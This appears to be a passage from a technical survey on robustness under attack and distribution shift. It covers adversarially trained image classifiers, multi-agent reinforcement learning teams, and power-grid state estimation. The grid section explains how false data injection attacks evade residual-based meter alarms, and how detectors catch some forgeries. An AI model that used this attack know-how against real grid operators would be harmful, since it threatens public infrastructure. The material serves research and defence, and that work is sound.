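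Averaging gives no protection against an ℓ∞ attack, because the attacker can move both features by ε at once. The spurious feature becomes an advantage again if it has a larger scale. If it equals three times the target, a model can predict perfectly by giving that feature a weight of 1/3 and ignoring the core feature, and a change of ε moves the prediction by only ε/3. Adversarial training then favors dropping the core feature. If the spurious correlation later reversed, the model would predict the negative of the target.

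### The loss under attack

Moayeri and colleagues prove a formula for the expected squared error under attack when the features and noise are Gaussian and the target depends linearly on the core features:

L = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

Here σ² is the ordinary mean squared error, θ is the list of weights, c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁². The size ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights for ℓ2 attacks, and the sum of the weights' absolute values for ℓ∞ attacks. The formula follows because the attacker's best move is to push the prediction further in whichever direction it is already wrong, which adds ε‖θ‖ to the size of every error.

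The formula also covers a spurious feature that tracks the target imperfectly. Suppose the core feature still equals the target, while the spurious feature equals the target plus noise and has correlation ρ with the target. Ordinary training gives the spurious feature no weight. Adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks gives it weight once ε exceeds 0.8√(1 − ρ²) standard deviations of the target. That threshold is 0.35 standard deviations when ρ is 0.9 and 0.11 when ρ is 0.99. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks never gives the spurious feature weight.

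This analysis treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input. That is fairly accurate for a background, but not for an object's colour, because the colour is mixed up with the object's shape.

### Twenty hardened classifiers

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained networks on five benchmarks. The networks were ResNets, a standard design for image classification, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Ten were trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks, with five attack strengths for each type.

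The ImageNet-9 benchmark pastes objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from photographs of the same class or from random ones. Random backgrounds reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 by 9.7 per cent in relative terms, and that of the ResNet50 with the strongest ℓ2 training by 18.9 per cent. In percentage points, nine of the ten ℓ2 networks lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did.

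In the Waterbirds benchmark, 95 per cent of the training birds appear on a matching background, such as a landbird on land. When the background did not match, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks. Two further benchmarks add noise to different parts of an image to test which parts matter. Both kinds of training made the object matter less relative to the background on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, but only ℓ2 training did so on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that typical backgrounds differ less when there are a thousand classes, so the spurious features have a smaller scale. That would fit the theory, but they did not measure the scale.

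The fifth benchmark, ObjectNet, consists of photos of household objects taken in homes from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Hardened networks are less accurate in general, so Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy. This ratio was lower for hardened networks. The ratio stayed about the same for images with added noise or blur, which damage both the object and the background.

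*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports results in the same direction, but they complicate the explanation. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two networks after ordinary training and after ℓ∞ adversarial training. Swin-B is a newer, transformer-based design.

| Test images | ResNet50 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 → 66.1 | 83.4 → 76.8 |
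| ObjectNet | 17.9 → 9.1 | 25.5 → 15.5 |
| Unusual viewpoints | 12.5 → 7.5 | 20.2 → 11.8 |
| Art and cartoons | 35.4 → 40.3 | 46.6 → 53.5 |

Accuracy also fell on images that vary the viewpoint, so part of the loss on ObjectNet is probably unrelated to backgrounds. ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds are better evidence about the effect of backgrounds because they change nothing else. Hardening helped on art and cartoons. Liu and colleagues attribute this to hardened classifiers relying more on shape and less on texture, which drawings change most. Adversarial training can therefore harm or help "robustness to distribution shift", depending on the shift.

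Moayeri and colleagues also showed that a spurious feature can protect a classifier. They tinted the images in a small training set red or green according to their class, and trained networks in the ordinary way. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. Accuracy rose by up to four times as much under attack as it did without an attack.

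### When ℓ∞ changes help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which ℓ∞ changes to the training data make a classifier more robust to distribution shift. Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the classifier does, so they replaced it with two stages:

1. Fit a linear classifier to clean data.
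2. Move every training example by a fixed amount in the direction that most hurts this classifier, and fit a second classifier to the moved data.

They then compared the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature was no longer correlated with the label.

In their data the label is 1 or −1. The core feature always agrees with the label, and the spurious feature agrees with it with probability ζ. Each feature forms two Gaussian clusters, and a feature's separability is the distance between its clusters relative to their spread. With moderate bias (ζ not far above one half), ℓ∞ changes improved accuracy on the test data over a wide range of separabilities. With severe bias, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one, and when the spurious feature was easier to separate, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes reduced accuracy.

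A rough calculation suggests why. An ℓ∞ attack moves both features by the same amount towards the wrong label, so the feature with the weaker average signal loses a larger share of its signal. Some examples contradict the spurious feature, which weakens its average signal even before the attack. The table assumes a change of 0.1 and gives each feature's average for examples labelled 1.

| Case | Core feature | Spurious feature |
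|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.6, equally separable | 1 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.1 |
| ζ = 0.95, core easier | 2 → 1.9 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| ζ = 0.95, spurious easier | 1 → 0.9 | 1.8 → 1.7 |

Under ℓ∞ attack, the spurious feature in the top row loses half its signal and the core feature loses a tenth. If every cluster has a variance of 1, the ratio of the spurious feature's weight to the core feature's falls from 0.10 to 0.06. An ℓ2 change of comparable size mainly weakens the core feature, which has the larger weight, and raises the ratio to 0.11. In the bottom row, the core feature loses a larger share of its signal than the spurious feature does, even under ℓ∞ attack.

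These conditions might explain why Moayeri and colleagues, in a further set of larger ResNets, found cases where ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which their theory does not predict. But Wang and colleagues analysed only linear classifiers and very small changes, and their only tests used synthetic Gaussian data with two features. Ordinary adversarial training, with a new attack at every step, gave similar results on that data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images, so a designer cannot yet use the conditions to predict whether hardening a particular classifier will help, and testing it on changed backgrounds is more reliable.

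### Attack in new surroundings

None of these tests combined changed surroundings with an attack. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 hardened classifiers on both familiar and shifted images. The shifts included fog, blur, new photographs and changes of style. For classifiers trained against ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy on attacked images averaged 18 percentage points lower on shifted images than on familiar ones for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and 27 points lower for ImageNet.

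Classifiers that withstood more attacks on familiar images usually withstood more on shifted ones, and the relation was roughly linear. Li and colleagues extrapolated from it that an ImageNet classifier that withstood every attack on familiar images would still label only 43 per cent of attacked, shifted images correctly. When the shift is fog, a ten-point gain in accuracy under attack on familiar ImageNet images brings a gain of only about one point on foggy ones.

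Methods designed only for natural shifts did not protect classifiers against attacks on shifted images. One of the best methods classified 83.5 per cent of shifted CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.5 per cent when an attacker also altered them. A method that combined adversarial training with a technique for distribution shift reached 26.2 per cent, below the 30.2 per cent that adversarial training alone reached on the same network. Protection against small pixel changes also transferred poorly to some other kinds of attack, a problem that also occurs in reinforcement learning.

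Training on much more varied data looks more promising. CLIP is an OpenAI model that matches images with text and can name objects without training on a fixed list of classes. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained their own version, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start on a web-scale dataset. In *Double Visual Defense*, they compared it with FARE and TeCoA, two methods that harden a finished CLIP model with a short round of training on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attack can change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range, and ordinary CLIP's accuracy under attack comes from a higher-resolution version.

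| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet under attack | ObjectNet under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75.5 | 68.9 | 0 | 0 |
| FARE, mild version | 74.5 | 53.4 | 17.4 | 4.7 |
| TeCoA, strong version | 74.9 | 39.6 | 42.5 | 13.1 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 63.3 | 60.0 | 42.9 |

All four models score within one point of each other on clean ImageNet pictures, so testing on those alone would not reveal the damage. TeCoA loses more than two thirds of its protection when the attack moves to ObjectNet, whereas ΔCLIP loses less than a third. ΔCLIP was trained adversarially from the start, but it is also larger and used different training data, which may explain part of its advantage. Hardening may not have caused all the damage in the middle rows either, since a short round of ordinary training on ImageNet might also have narrowed what CLIP can recognise.

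Hardened CLIP models have other weaknesses outside their threat model. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested them on photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a handwritten label, which an attacker can make with only a pen and a sticker. The hardened models did worse than ordinary CLIP.

An attacker may also be able to choose an object's surroundings. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find which pairing of eight backgrounds with eight kinds of object caused the most errors. On new photographs, 14 other classifiers averaged 43.7 per cent accuracy with this pairing and 50.3 per cent with random ones. Aeroplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the difference. An attacker could therefore search for harmful backgrounds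 without access to the target classifier. Li did not study adversarial training, but hardening that increases a classifier's reliance on backgrounds would make such an attack more effective.

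## Teams of agents tested under thirteen kinds of disturbance

The hardened classifiers lost much of their protection against unfamiliar kinds of change. Simin Li and colleagues looked for the same problem in teams of cooperating agents. Their *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2025, reports 82,620 evaluations of teams that handle objects with robot hands, fly quadrotors in a swarm, manage traffic or control the voltage on a power network. Teams that coped well with disturbed observations often coped less well with disturbed actions or a changed environment.

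### Robustness and resilience

Each team gets two scores for every disturbance. Robustness is its average return during the disturbance. Resilience is its average return after the disturbance ends, starting from whatever state the team was left in. On a power grid, robustness would be how much of the supply survives an earthquake, and resilience would be how well the grid returns to normal afterwards. The policy stays fixed in both cases, whereas Zouitine and colleagues use "resilience" to mean recovery through further learning.

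Two quadrotor teams show how the scores can differ. In one, each quadrotor had to fly to its own goal while an attacker slightly falsified all observations. The quadrotors got close but kept drifting away. Once the attack stopped, they reached their goals easily, so the team was resilient but not robust.

The other team was robust but not resilient. It reached a shared goal with only minor collisions, despite more and larger obstacles. In the recovery test, it started close to the goal, a position its training had not prepared it for, and one quadrotor accelerated too fast and overshot.

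Neither score is a robust guarantee, because both are averages. The two scores are also linked by design, because a team that withstands a disturbance well will usually be in a better state to recover when the disturbance ends.

### The tests

The 18 tasks come from four simulators. In six tasks, two robot hands perform actions such as stacking blocks or catching a thrown object. In another six, quadrotors hold a formation or swap places without colliding. The three traffic tasks involve signals on a five-by-five street grid and cars driving in a convoy. In the three voltage tasks, 6, 22 or 38 agents adjust solar inverters to keep the network's voltage within limits.

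Simin Li and colleagues trained the teams without disturbances, using one of three algorithms for each team. Two of these, MAPPO and HAPPO, are multi-agent versions of PPO. The third, MADDPG, adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training. The researchers changed one training setting at a time, such as the learning rate or the network size, for a total of 34 variants. They trained each variant on 18 tasks with 5 random seeds per task, which produced 3,060 teams. They then evaluated each team 27 times: once without a disturbance, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience.

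Twelve of the thirteen disturbances come from the six types in this table.

| Target | Random | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gaussian noise | The error that most changes the agent's action probabilities | Errors chosen by an attacker trained to lower long-run reward |
| Actions | Random actions | The action with the lowest estimated value | Actions from a policy trained to lower the team's reward |

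Each type affects either all agents at a strength of 0.1 or a single agent at 0.2. For observations, the strength limits the size of the error. For actions, it is the probability that the disturbing policy replaces the agent's own policy, although an appendix gives a probability of 1 for the learned attack on a single agent.

The thirteenth disturbance changes the environment. The simulator draws 50 random settings from fixed ranges, such as solar output between 70 and 130 per cent of normal, and the team's score is the worst of the 50 results.

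### What carried over

Simin Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between the teams' scores under each pair of disturbances. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Correlations were higher between two observation disturbances or two action disturbances than between disturbances of different types (observation, action and environment).

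An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ more than chance would explain, gave F(2, 153) = 9.53 for robustness and F(2, 153) = 14.51 for resilience, both with p < 0.001. Simin Li and colleagues call the three kinds of disturbance uncorrelated, but the test shows only that correlations between kinds are lower, not zero.

Scores were also less closely correlated when one disturbance affected all agents and the other a single agent (F(1, 142) = 4.36 for robustness and F(1, 142) = 7.00 for resilience, both p < 0.05). Simin Li and colleagues use this to explain why M3DDPG, an earlier method that trains teams against small disturbances to every agent, fails when a large disturbance hits only one agent.

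The evidence for this second result is weaker than it looks. Judging by the figures in brackets, the two tests used 156 and 144 correlations. But thirteen disturbances form only 78 different pairs, and the twelve that target agents form 66. The tests therefore seem to count each pair twice, which roughly doubles F.

| Comparison | Score | Reported F | F with each pair counted once (approximate) | F needed for p < 0.05 |
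|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation, action or environment | Robustness | 9.53 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Observation, action or environment | Resilience | 14.51 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| All agents or one | Robustness | 4.36 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| All agents or one | Resilience | 7.00 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The difference between kinds of disturbance remains significant after this correction, but the difference between all agents and one does not. The corrected values are still rough, because the test assumes independent data and many of the pairs share a disturbance.

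Teams trained to resist one kind of disturbance provide more direct evidence. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) describes a way to prepare a team for an attacker who takes over one of its members. Its teams performed close to the best achievable level under that attack, but Simin Li and colleagues report that they remained vulnerable to false observations.

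A team's ordinary score predicted its robustness well only when the disturbance was mild. This relation weakened as disturbances did more damage, and the trend was nearly linear (r = 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience, both with p < 0.001).

The algorithms were about equally robust overall. MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, probably because its agents trained with noisy actions throughout, while MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations.

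In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a training setting had a larger effect than changing the algorithm. Letting all agents share one network, a common way to speed up learning, often made teams less robust. Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by an average of 35 per cent and resilience by 60 per cent. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the same scores were used to choose the settings and to measure the improvement.

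### Chance and attack through the same channel

Each group of observation or action disturbances contains random, greedy and learned versions, so the higher correlations within a group suggest that teams that coped well with random sensor noise also tended to cope well with deliberately falsified readings. Knowing what was disturbed helped more in predicting which teams would do well than knowing whether chance or an attacker disturbed it. A designer might therefore first list which parts of a system can go wrong, then ask who or what could cause each failure.

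However, a correlation does not measure how much damage each disturbance does. Zhang and colleagues' strongest attack on the ordinary Hopper, for example, did almost ten times as much damage as random noise of the same size. If that ratio were the same for every robot, the losses from noise and from attack would still correlate perfectly. Tests with random noise may therefore help to choose between policies, but they can badly underestimate the loss from an attack.

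The correlations may also have other causes. A team that never learned its task will do badly under every disturbance, which raises all the correlations. Pooling the three algorithms probably lowers the correlation between observation and action scores, because MADDPG is strong where the other two are weak. Repeating the analysis within each algorithm and among competent teams only would show whether the pattern holds.

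None of these 3,060 teams had trained to resist disturbances. Their differences in robustness were side effects of ordinary training settings, so the correlations do not show that deliberately training a team against random noise would protect it from an attacker.

The disturbances were also fairly small. The link between ordinary and disturbed scores weakened as the damage grew, so the link between random and deliberate disturbances might weaken too. The study did not test this across a range of strengths.

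The evidence on changed environments is even thinner, because only one of the thirteen disturbances changes the environment. Some of its settings change the reward for a collision rather than a physical condition. The separation between observation and action disturbances is better supported, with six versions of each.

Simin Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to raise its reward. Teams trained with Q-learning might behave differently.

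Both scores also depend on reward alone, so they can miss a safety failure. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) falsified the observations of some members of teams trained with safety constraints. The attack caused many more safety violations while the teams still earned about their normal reward. They also proved an upper limit on the added violations, which grows with the square of the number of attacked agents but only linearly with the size of the false readings. The growth with the number of agents is another reason to test attacks on one agent separately from attacks on many.

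### Disturbances in combination

Simin Li and colleagues applied one disturbance at a time. If robustness to the three kinds were unrelated, only one team in a thousand would be in the top tenth for all three. Even that team might fail if two disturbances occurred together, as in the river crossing.

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark published at the ICLR conference, can produce such combinations. It has more than 60 tasks and can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment, either at random or through an adversary. Users can, for example, combine sensor noise with a person interfering in the robot's workspace. But the reported experiments disturb only one of these four parts at a time.

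Even so, the tested algorithms often did badly. PPO's score on HalfCheetah fell quickly as noise in observations or actions increased, especially when the noise appeared only after training. Teams trained with MAPPO also did worse under disturbance, though less so when it affected only some agents.

Two of the results are relevant to the findings of Simin Li and colleagues. When door positions or object colours changed, agents trained against learned observation attacks did worse than agents trained for such changes, which fits the view that protection is specific to what is disturbed. In another test, errors that a language model chose for a simulated robot's observations did more damage than random errors from the same range, so how the errors were chosen mattered even though the channel was the same. Gu and colleagues did not calculate correlations between disturbances, so their benchmark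 results cannot confirm the larger pattern.

In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) later combined attacks on the observations and actions of simulated predators hunting in a team. The combined attack did more damage to undefended teams than either attack alone in 10 of 12 tests. Existing defences against a single kind of attack did not stop it.

The joint attack could alter both observations and actions, up to the full limit for each, so it was likely to do more damage than either attack alone. The effects were also small. In the test with the largest loss, attacking observations alone reduced the team's reward by 5.5 points, attacking actions alone reduced it by 15.3, and attacking both reduced it by 19.3, or about 10 per cent of the normal reward. The combined loss was close to the sum of the separate losses.

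Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, found larger effects in single agents. They tested the strongest method that learns by interacting with a simulator and the strongest that learns from recorded data, each on a walking task and a pushing task. In the walking task, they changed several things at once, including the robot's body, its motor commands, the outside forces on it and the delay before it acts. Both methods scored less than half their normal result under the combined changes, worse than under any single change.

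Chen and colleagues also found that the kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do best. One method trained against false observations was the best for both disturbed observations and disturbed actions, so protection sometimes carries over from one kind of disturbance to another. Their combined tests imitate the differences between a simulator and a real robot, but do not include an attacker who exploits them.

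## Power grids with forged readings, cut lines and a changing energy mix

A grid operator can lose a line in a storm, receive false readings from an attacker and face an unfamiliar mix of wind and solar power in the same week. Engineers check for false readings with a statistical alarm designed for broken meters. Researchers use other tests for programs that run the grid, such as an opponent that cuts lines or energy mixes that were not included in their training.

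### The alarm for broken meters

Operators collect more readings than they need to work out what the grid is doing, and use the surplus to check the meters. State estimation finds the grid state that best fits all the readings together. In its simplified linear form, the model is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables (voltage angles at the grid's nodes) and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The estimate x̂ minimises the sum of the squared differences between z and Hx, with more weight on more accurate meters. The difference z − Hx̂ is the residual.

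The operator divides each squared residual by the variance of its meter's error and adds up the results. If the meter errors are independent and normally distributed, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. The operator chooses a false-alarm rate, such as 5 per cent, and finds the threshold from the distribution.

Suppose three meters along a line measure the same power flow, each with a typical error of 0.1 megawatts, and read 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0. The estimate is their average, 10.0, and the weighted sum of squared residuals is 2, below the threshold of 5.99. If the first meter breaks and reads 3 megawatts too high, the estimate rises to 11.0, the residuals are 2.1, −1.1 and −1.0, and the sum rises to 662. The operator gets an alarm, removes the meter with the largest residual and estimates again from the other two.

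### Errors that fit a possible grid

Now suppose an attacker adds 3 to all three readings. The estimate moves to 13.0 and the residuals stay at 0.1, −0.1 and 0, so there is no alarm. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works in any linear model. The attacker picks an error c for the state variables and adds Hc to the readings, which is the change they would show if the grid's state really had moved by c. The estimate moves by c as well, and the new residual is

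z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual does not change at all, however large c is, so no test based on the residual can detect the attack.

According to *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2013), an attacker can go undetected exactly when the meters it doesn't control are too few to determine the grid's state. In the example, the attacker needs all three meters, because any honest one would still reveal the true flow. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that any m − n + 1 meters are always enough, which is 824 meters for a test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 readings. An attacker who can choose which meters to control needs far fewer. Four were enough to introduce some error undetected, and ten were usually enough to introduce a chosen error into one chosen state variable.

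Kim and colleagues found that an attacker who sets off the alarm on purpose can shift the estimate with about half the number of meters usually needed. Suppose the attacker controls only the first two of three meters and adds 3 to both. The readings are 13.1, 12.9 and 10.0, the estimate is 12.0, and the residuals are 1.1, 0.9 and −2.0. The untampered meter has the largest residual, so the operator removes it. The two forged readings nearly match, so the alarm stops and the estimate becomes 13.0.

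### When the layout changes

Attacks that forge meter readings are hard to carry out. In the journal version of their paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes often because of daily maintenance and failures. Usually only the control centre has this information. Many of the meters are in guarded substations, and experienced staff may notice that something is wrong even without an alarm. The linear model also becomes inaccurate on large grids, which may limit the damage.

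An error in the attacker's model can therefore protect the operator. Suppose a switch now sends half the flow down another route before it reaches the third meter, so the true readings are 10.1, 9.9 and 5.0. The operator knows about the switch, but the attacker does not. If the attacker adds 3 to every reading, the residuals are about −0.2, −0.4 and 1.3, and the weighted sum is 202. Kim and colleagues mention a defence in which the operator deliberately creates this situation by altering the electrical properties of some lines, then checks whether the readings respond as they should.

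If the operator is the one with the outdated model, the same change helps the attacker. The unaltered readings of 10.1, 9.9 and 5.0 now set off the alarm. The attacker can hide the diverted flow by adding 5 to the third reading, which makes all three match again. This requires forging only one meter, compared with the three needed to fake a change. The diverted power may then be overloading a line that the operator believes is lightly used.

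### Detection in 2026

Real power flow is nonlinear, which makes it harder to forge a consistent set of readings. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) describes this as an advantage for the operator that disappears if the attacker knows the estimated state. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe the problem geometrically. All physically possible readings form a curved surface, and the residual test measures the distance from that surface, so an attacker can move the readings along it without increasing the distance. The attacker does not need the operator's model, because a neural network can learn the surface from old readings and the general form of the power-flow equations.

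Some learned attacks can be detected because their readings agree too well. If all three meters in the example read exactly 13.0, the weighted sum is zero, while genuine readings would give a sum below 0.05 only 2.5 per cent of the time. The ordinary alarm misses this because only large sums trigger it. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) studied three attacks in which a neural network replaces all the readings with invented ones. The networks reproduced the predictable part of the readings but little of the random meter error. On a 14-node grid, the median sum was 40.2 for genuine readings and between 1.9 and 10.0 for forged ones.

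The ordinary alarm caught 1 to 5 per cent of these attacks, about the same as its false-alarm rate. A two-sided alarm, which also reacts to very small sums, caught 89 to 99 per cent with a similar rate of false alarms. But Yichen Liu and colleagues did not consider attackers who adapt to the new alarm, such as by adding random noise to the forged readings. The 2009 attack also evades the two-sided alarm, because adding Hc to real readings preserves their noise.

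The same group then tested attack detection after a change in the grid's layout, which combines a distribution shift with an attack. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) reports the results below as F1 scores. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, and a perfect detector scores 1.

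| Detector on the 14-node grid | Familiar layout | Changed layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network using raw readings | 0.750 | 0.000 |
| Neural network using the weighted sum | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Two-sided alarm | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Ordinary alarm | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The weighted sum works in changed layouts because its normal distribution depends only on m − n, the number of surplus readings. Yichen Liu and colleagues prove that honest readings have a higher expected sum than forged ones by at least

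(1 − c)(m − n) − b

where c limits the random variation in the forged readings relative to real meter noise, and b limits their systematic error. This is a joint guarantee of a limited kind. It holds for every layout with the same number of surplus readings, but only for attackers whose forgeries are less noisy than real meters. If an attacker reproduces the noise fully, c is 1 and the guaranteed gap is gone. The guarantee also concerns an average, so it does not ensure that the operator will detect any particular attack. Natural conditions can weaken the method too. When the meters' errors were correlated with one another, the F1 score of a two-sided rule fitted to normal data fell to about 0.64.

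An operator can also look for suspicious changes over time. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) compares two such tests. The first predicts the next estimate of the grid's state from recent ones and adds up the prediction errors, so an attacker can evade it by shifting the estimate slowly. The second learns which combinations of voltages and angles occur under normal loads and flags unusual ones, however slowly they arise. On a 118-node grid, the second test detected every attack that shifted an angle by at least 0.05 degrees per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it detected 48 per cent of attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the first test. Earlier work had shown that attackers can evade tests of the second kind by keeping their forged readings within the normal pattern.

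Hoque and colleagues also show that a detector's score depends heavily on how it is tested. Their detector for several kinds of cyberattack had an F1 score of 0.96 when they mixed training and test data from the same period. Testing it only on data recorded after the training data lowered the score to 0.88. Two adaptive attacks lowered it to 0.67 and 0.34, although these attacks changed the detector's inputs in ways a real attacker on a grid could not.

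### A contest for programs that run the grid

Operators have to act on their estimate of the grid's state. In the contest series "Learning to run a power network", led by the French grid operator RTE, programs choose the actions in a simulator. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which attracted over 300 participants.

A program controls the grid for a simulated week and can act every five minutes. It can reconnect lines and rearrange connections inside substations, which is cheap, or change the output of power plants, which is expensive. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects automatically and its power flows onto other lines, which may then overload. The run ends as soon as any consumer loses power.

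The contest had two tracks. In the robustness track, an opponent cut power lines. In the adaptability track, participants trained their programs on five energy mixes with 10 to 30 per cent renewables, and the organisers tested the programs on four other mixes, with 17, 22, 27 and 32 per cent. Only the last was outside the training range, by two percentage points.

Each program's score was its average over 24 test weeks. In each week, a program scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a program that does nothing, and 80 for completing the week. Lower running costs could earn up to 20 more points, but no team earned any.

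A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. It won the robustness track by a large margin over the runner-up, which scored 46.89. In the adaptability track, a rule-based program that simulated 200 selected actions came second with 49.32, so learning added little there. Comparing the two winning scores does not reveal which threat is worse, because the robustness track used a smaller grid.

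In the robustness track, every program failed to complete the same nine weeks, almost all of them in winter, when consumption is high. In the adaptability track, every program failed to complete the same seven weeks, all with 27 or 32 per cent renewables. Marot and colleagues judge that three of those seven were impossible because the grid was already badly overloaded at the start.

### How hostile was the opponent?

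*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) details the fixed rule that the opponent followed. Once every 24 hours, at a random time, the opponent cut one of ten lines for four hours. The probability of choosing a line was proportional to its current load divided by its average load. If there were only two lines, one at its usual 80 per cent of capacity and the other at 60 per cent instead of its usual 40, their weights would be 1 and 1.5. The opponent would cut the second line with probability 0.6, even though the first was at a higher percentage of its capacity.

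This opponent is much weaker than a worst-case adversary. Suppose the loss of one particular line would black out the grid during one hour each day. If that line carries 50 per cent more than usual and the other nine are at their averages, the opponent picks it with probability 1.5/10.5, or one in seven. It strikes during the critical hour with probability 1 in 24, so the chance of a blackout is 1 in 168 per day and about 4 per cent over a week. An adversary that could also cut only one line a day, but knew about the weakness, would cause a blackout on the first day.

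Omnes and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted attacks that were dangerous but spread fairly evenly over the lines, partly for realism and partly so that participants could not predict them. They did not train an opponent, the approach RARL had used for robots, because that would have required a varied set of reliable grid programs to train it against. In effect, the contest tested programs against frequent line failures that were somewhat more damaging than random ones.

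Even so, the opponent caused serious trouble. In one December week, only Baidu's program survived a 6 a.m. cut of a very high-voltage line. It took 20 actions over the next four hours, some in sequences too complex for human operators to work out. It failed after a later cut, which Marot and colleagues say a human could most probably have handled.

### Preparing with and without an opponent

An earlier contest, in 2020, was almost the same but had no opponent. Omnes and colleagues ran programs from both contests in both settings. Because these are new runs, the scores differ slightly from the official results.

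| Program | Opponent available in training | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, winner of both tracks | yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei | yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| State Grid of China | yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Baidu, earlier contest | no | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Simple baseline that reconnects lines | no | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The three programs prepared with an opponent did better in both settings than the one prepared without, so training against line cuts doesn't seem to have made them worse at ordinary operation, unlike the hardening of KataGo and the image classifiers. When the opponent appeared, the program prepared without one lost two thirds of its score, while Baidu's later program lost only a seventh.

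The evidence is thin, however. Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one strong program from the earlier contest. The later programs also differed in other ways. Baidu's, for example, gained about ten points from a new evolutionary training method in the last days of the contest. A fair comparison would train the same program twice, once with the opponent and once without. The test also used the same opponent the later programs had trained against, so it cannot show how they would do against a different one.

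A second test came closer to the worst case. At every step of the 24 test weeks, Omnes and colleagues simulated losing each of the ten lines in turn and checked whether another line would overload before the program could respond. The score gave 95 per cent of the weight to the worst fifth of the cuts. Baidu's winning program was the best prepared in almost every week. The Huawei and State Grid programs were no better prepared than the simple baseline, so they probably relied on repairing the damage after a cut.

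### Both threats in one test

No program in the 2020 contest was scored on line cuts and an unfamiliar energy mix together. Marot and colleagues describe the two problems as "orthogonal" and separated them to keep the contest manageable. But each threat could make the other worse, as in the river crossing, because a cut is likely to do more harm when a surge of wind power has already filled the neighbouring lines.

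The 2021 edition came closer to a combined test. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, describe a grid with up to 20 per cent renewables and a less predictable opponent. The opponent still cut one of the same ten lines about once a day, and only one at a time, but the timing varied more and the cuts lasted between two and eight hours. Participants trained in this environment, and Marot and colleagues mention no unfamiliar energy mix in the test, so the programs faced attacks and variable weather but no comparable distribution shift.

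The new feature let a program warn a human operator when it had low confidence in its plan. A warning counted if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a blackout, and a limited "attention budget" discouraged constant warnings. The winner completed 16 of the 24 weeks and gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures. When the best programs failed without a valid warning, it was often because the grid collapsed soon after the opponent cut a high-voltage line. Warnings are therefore better suited to problems that build gradually than to sudden attacks, and a real attacker could choose the moment that leaves the operator the least time.

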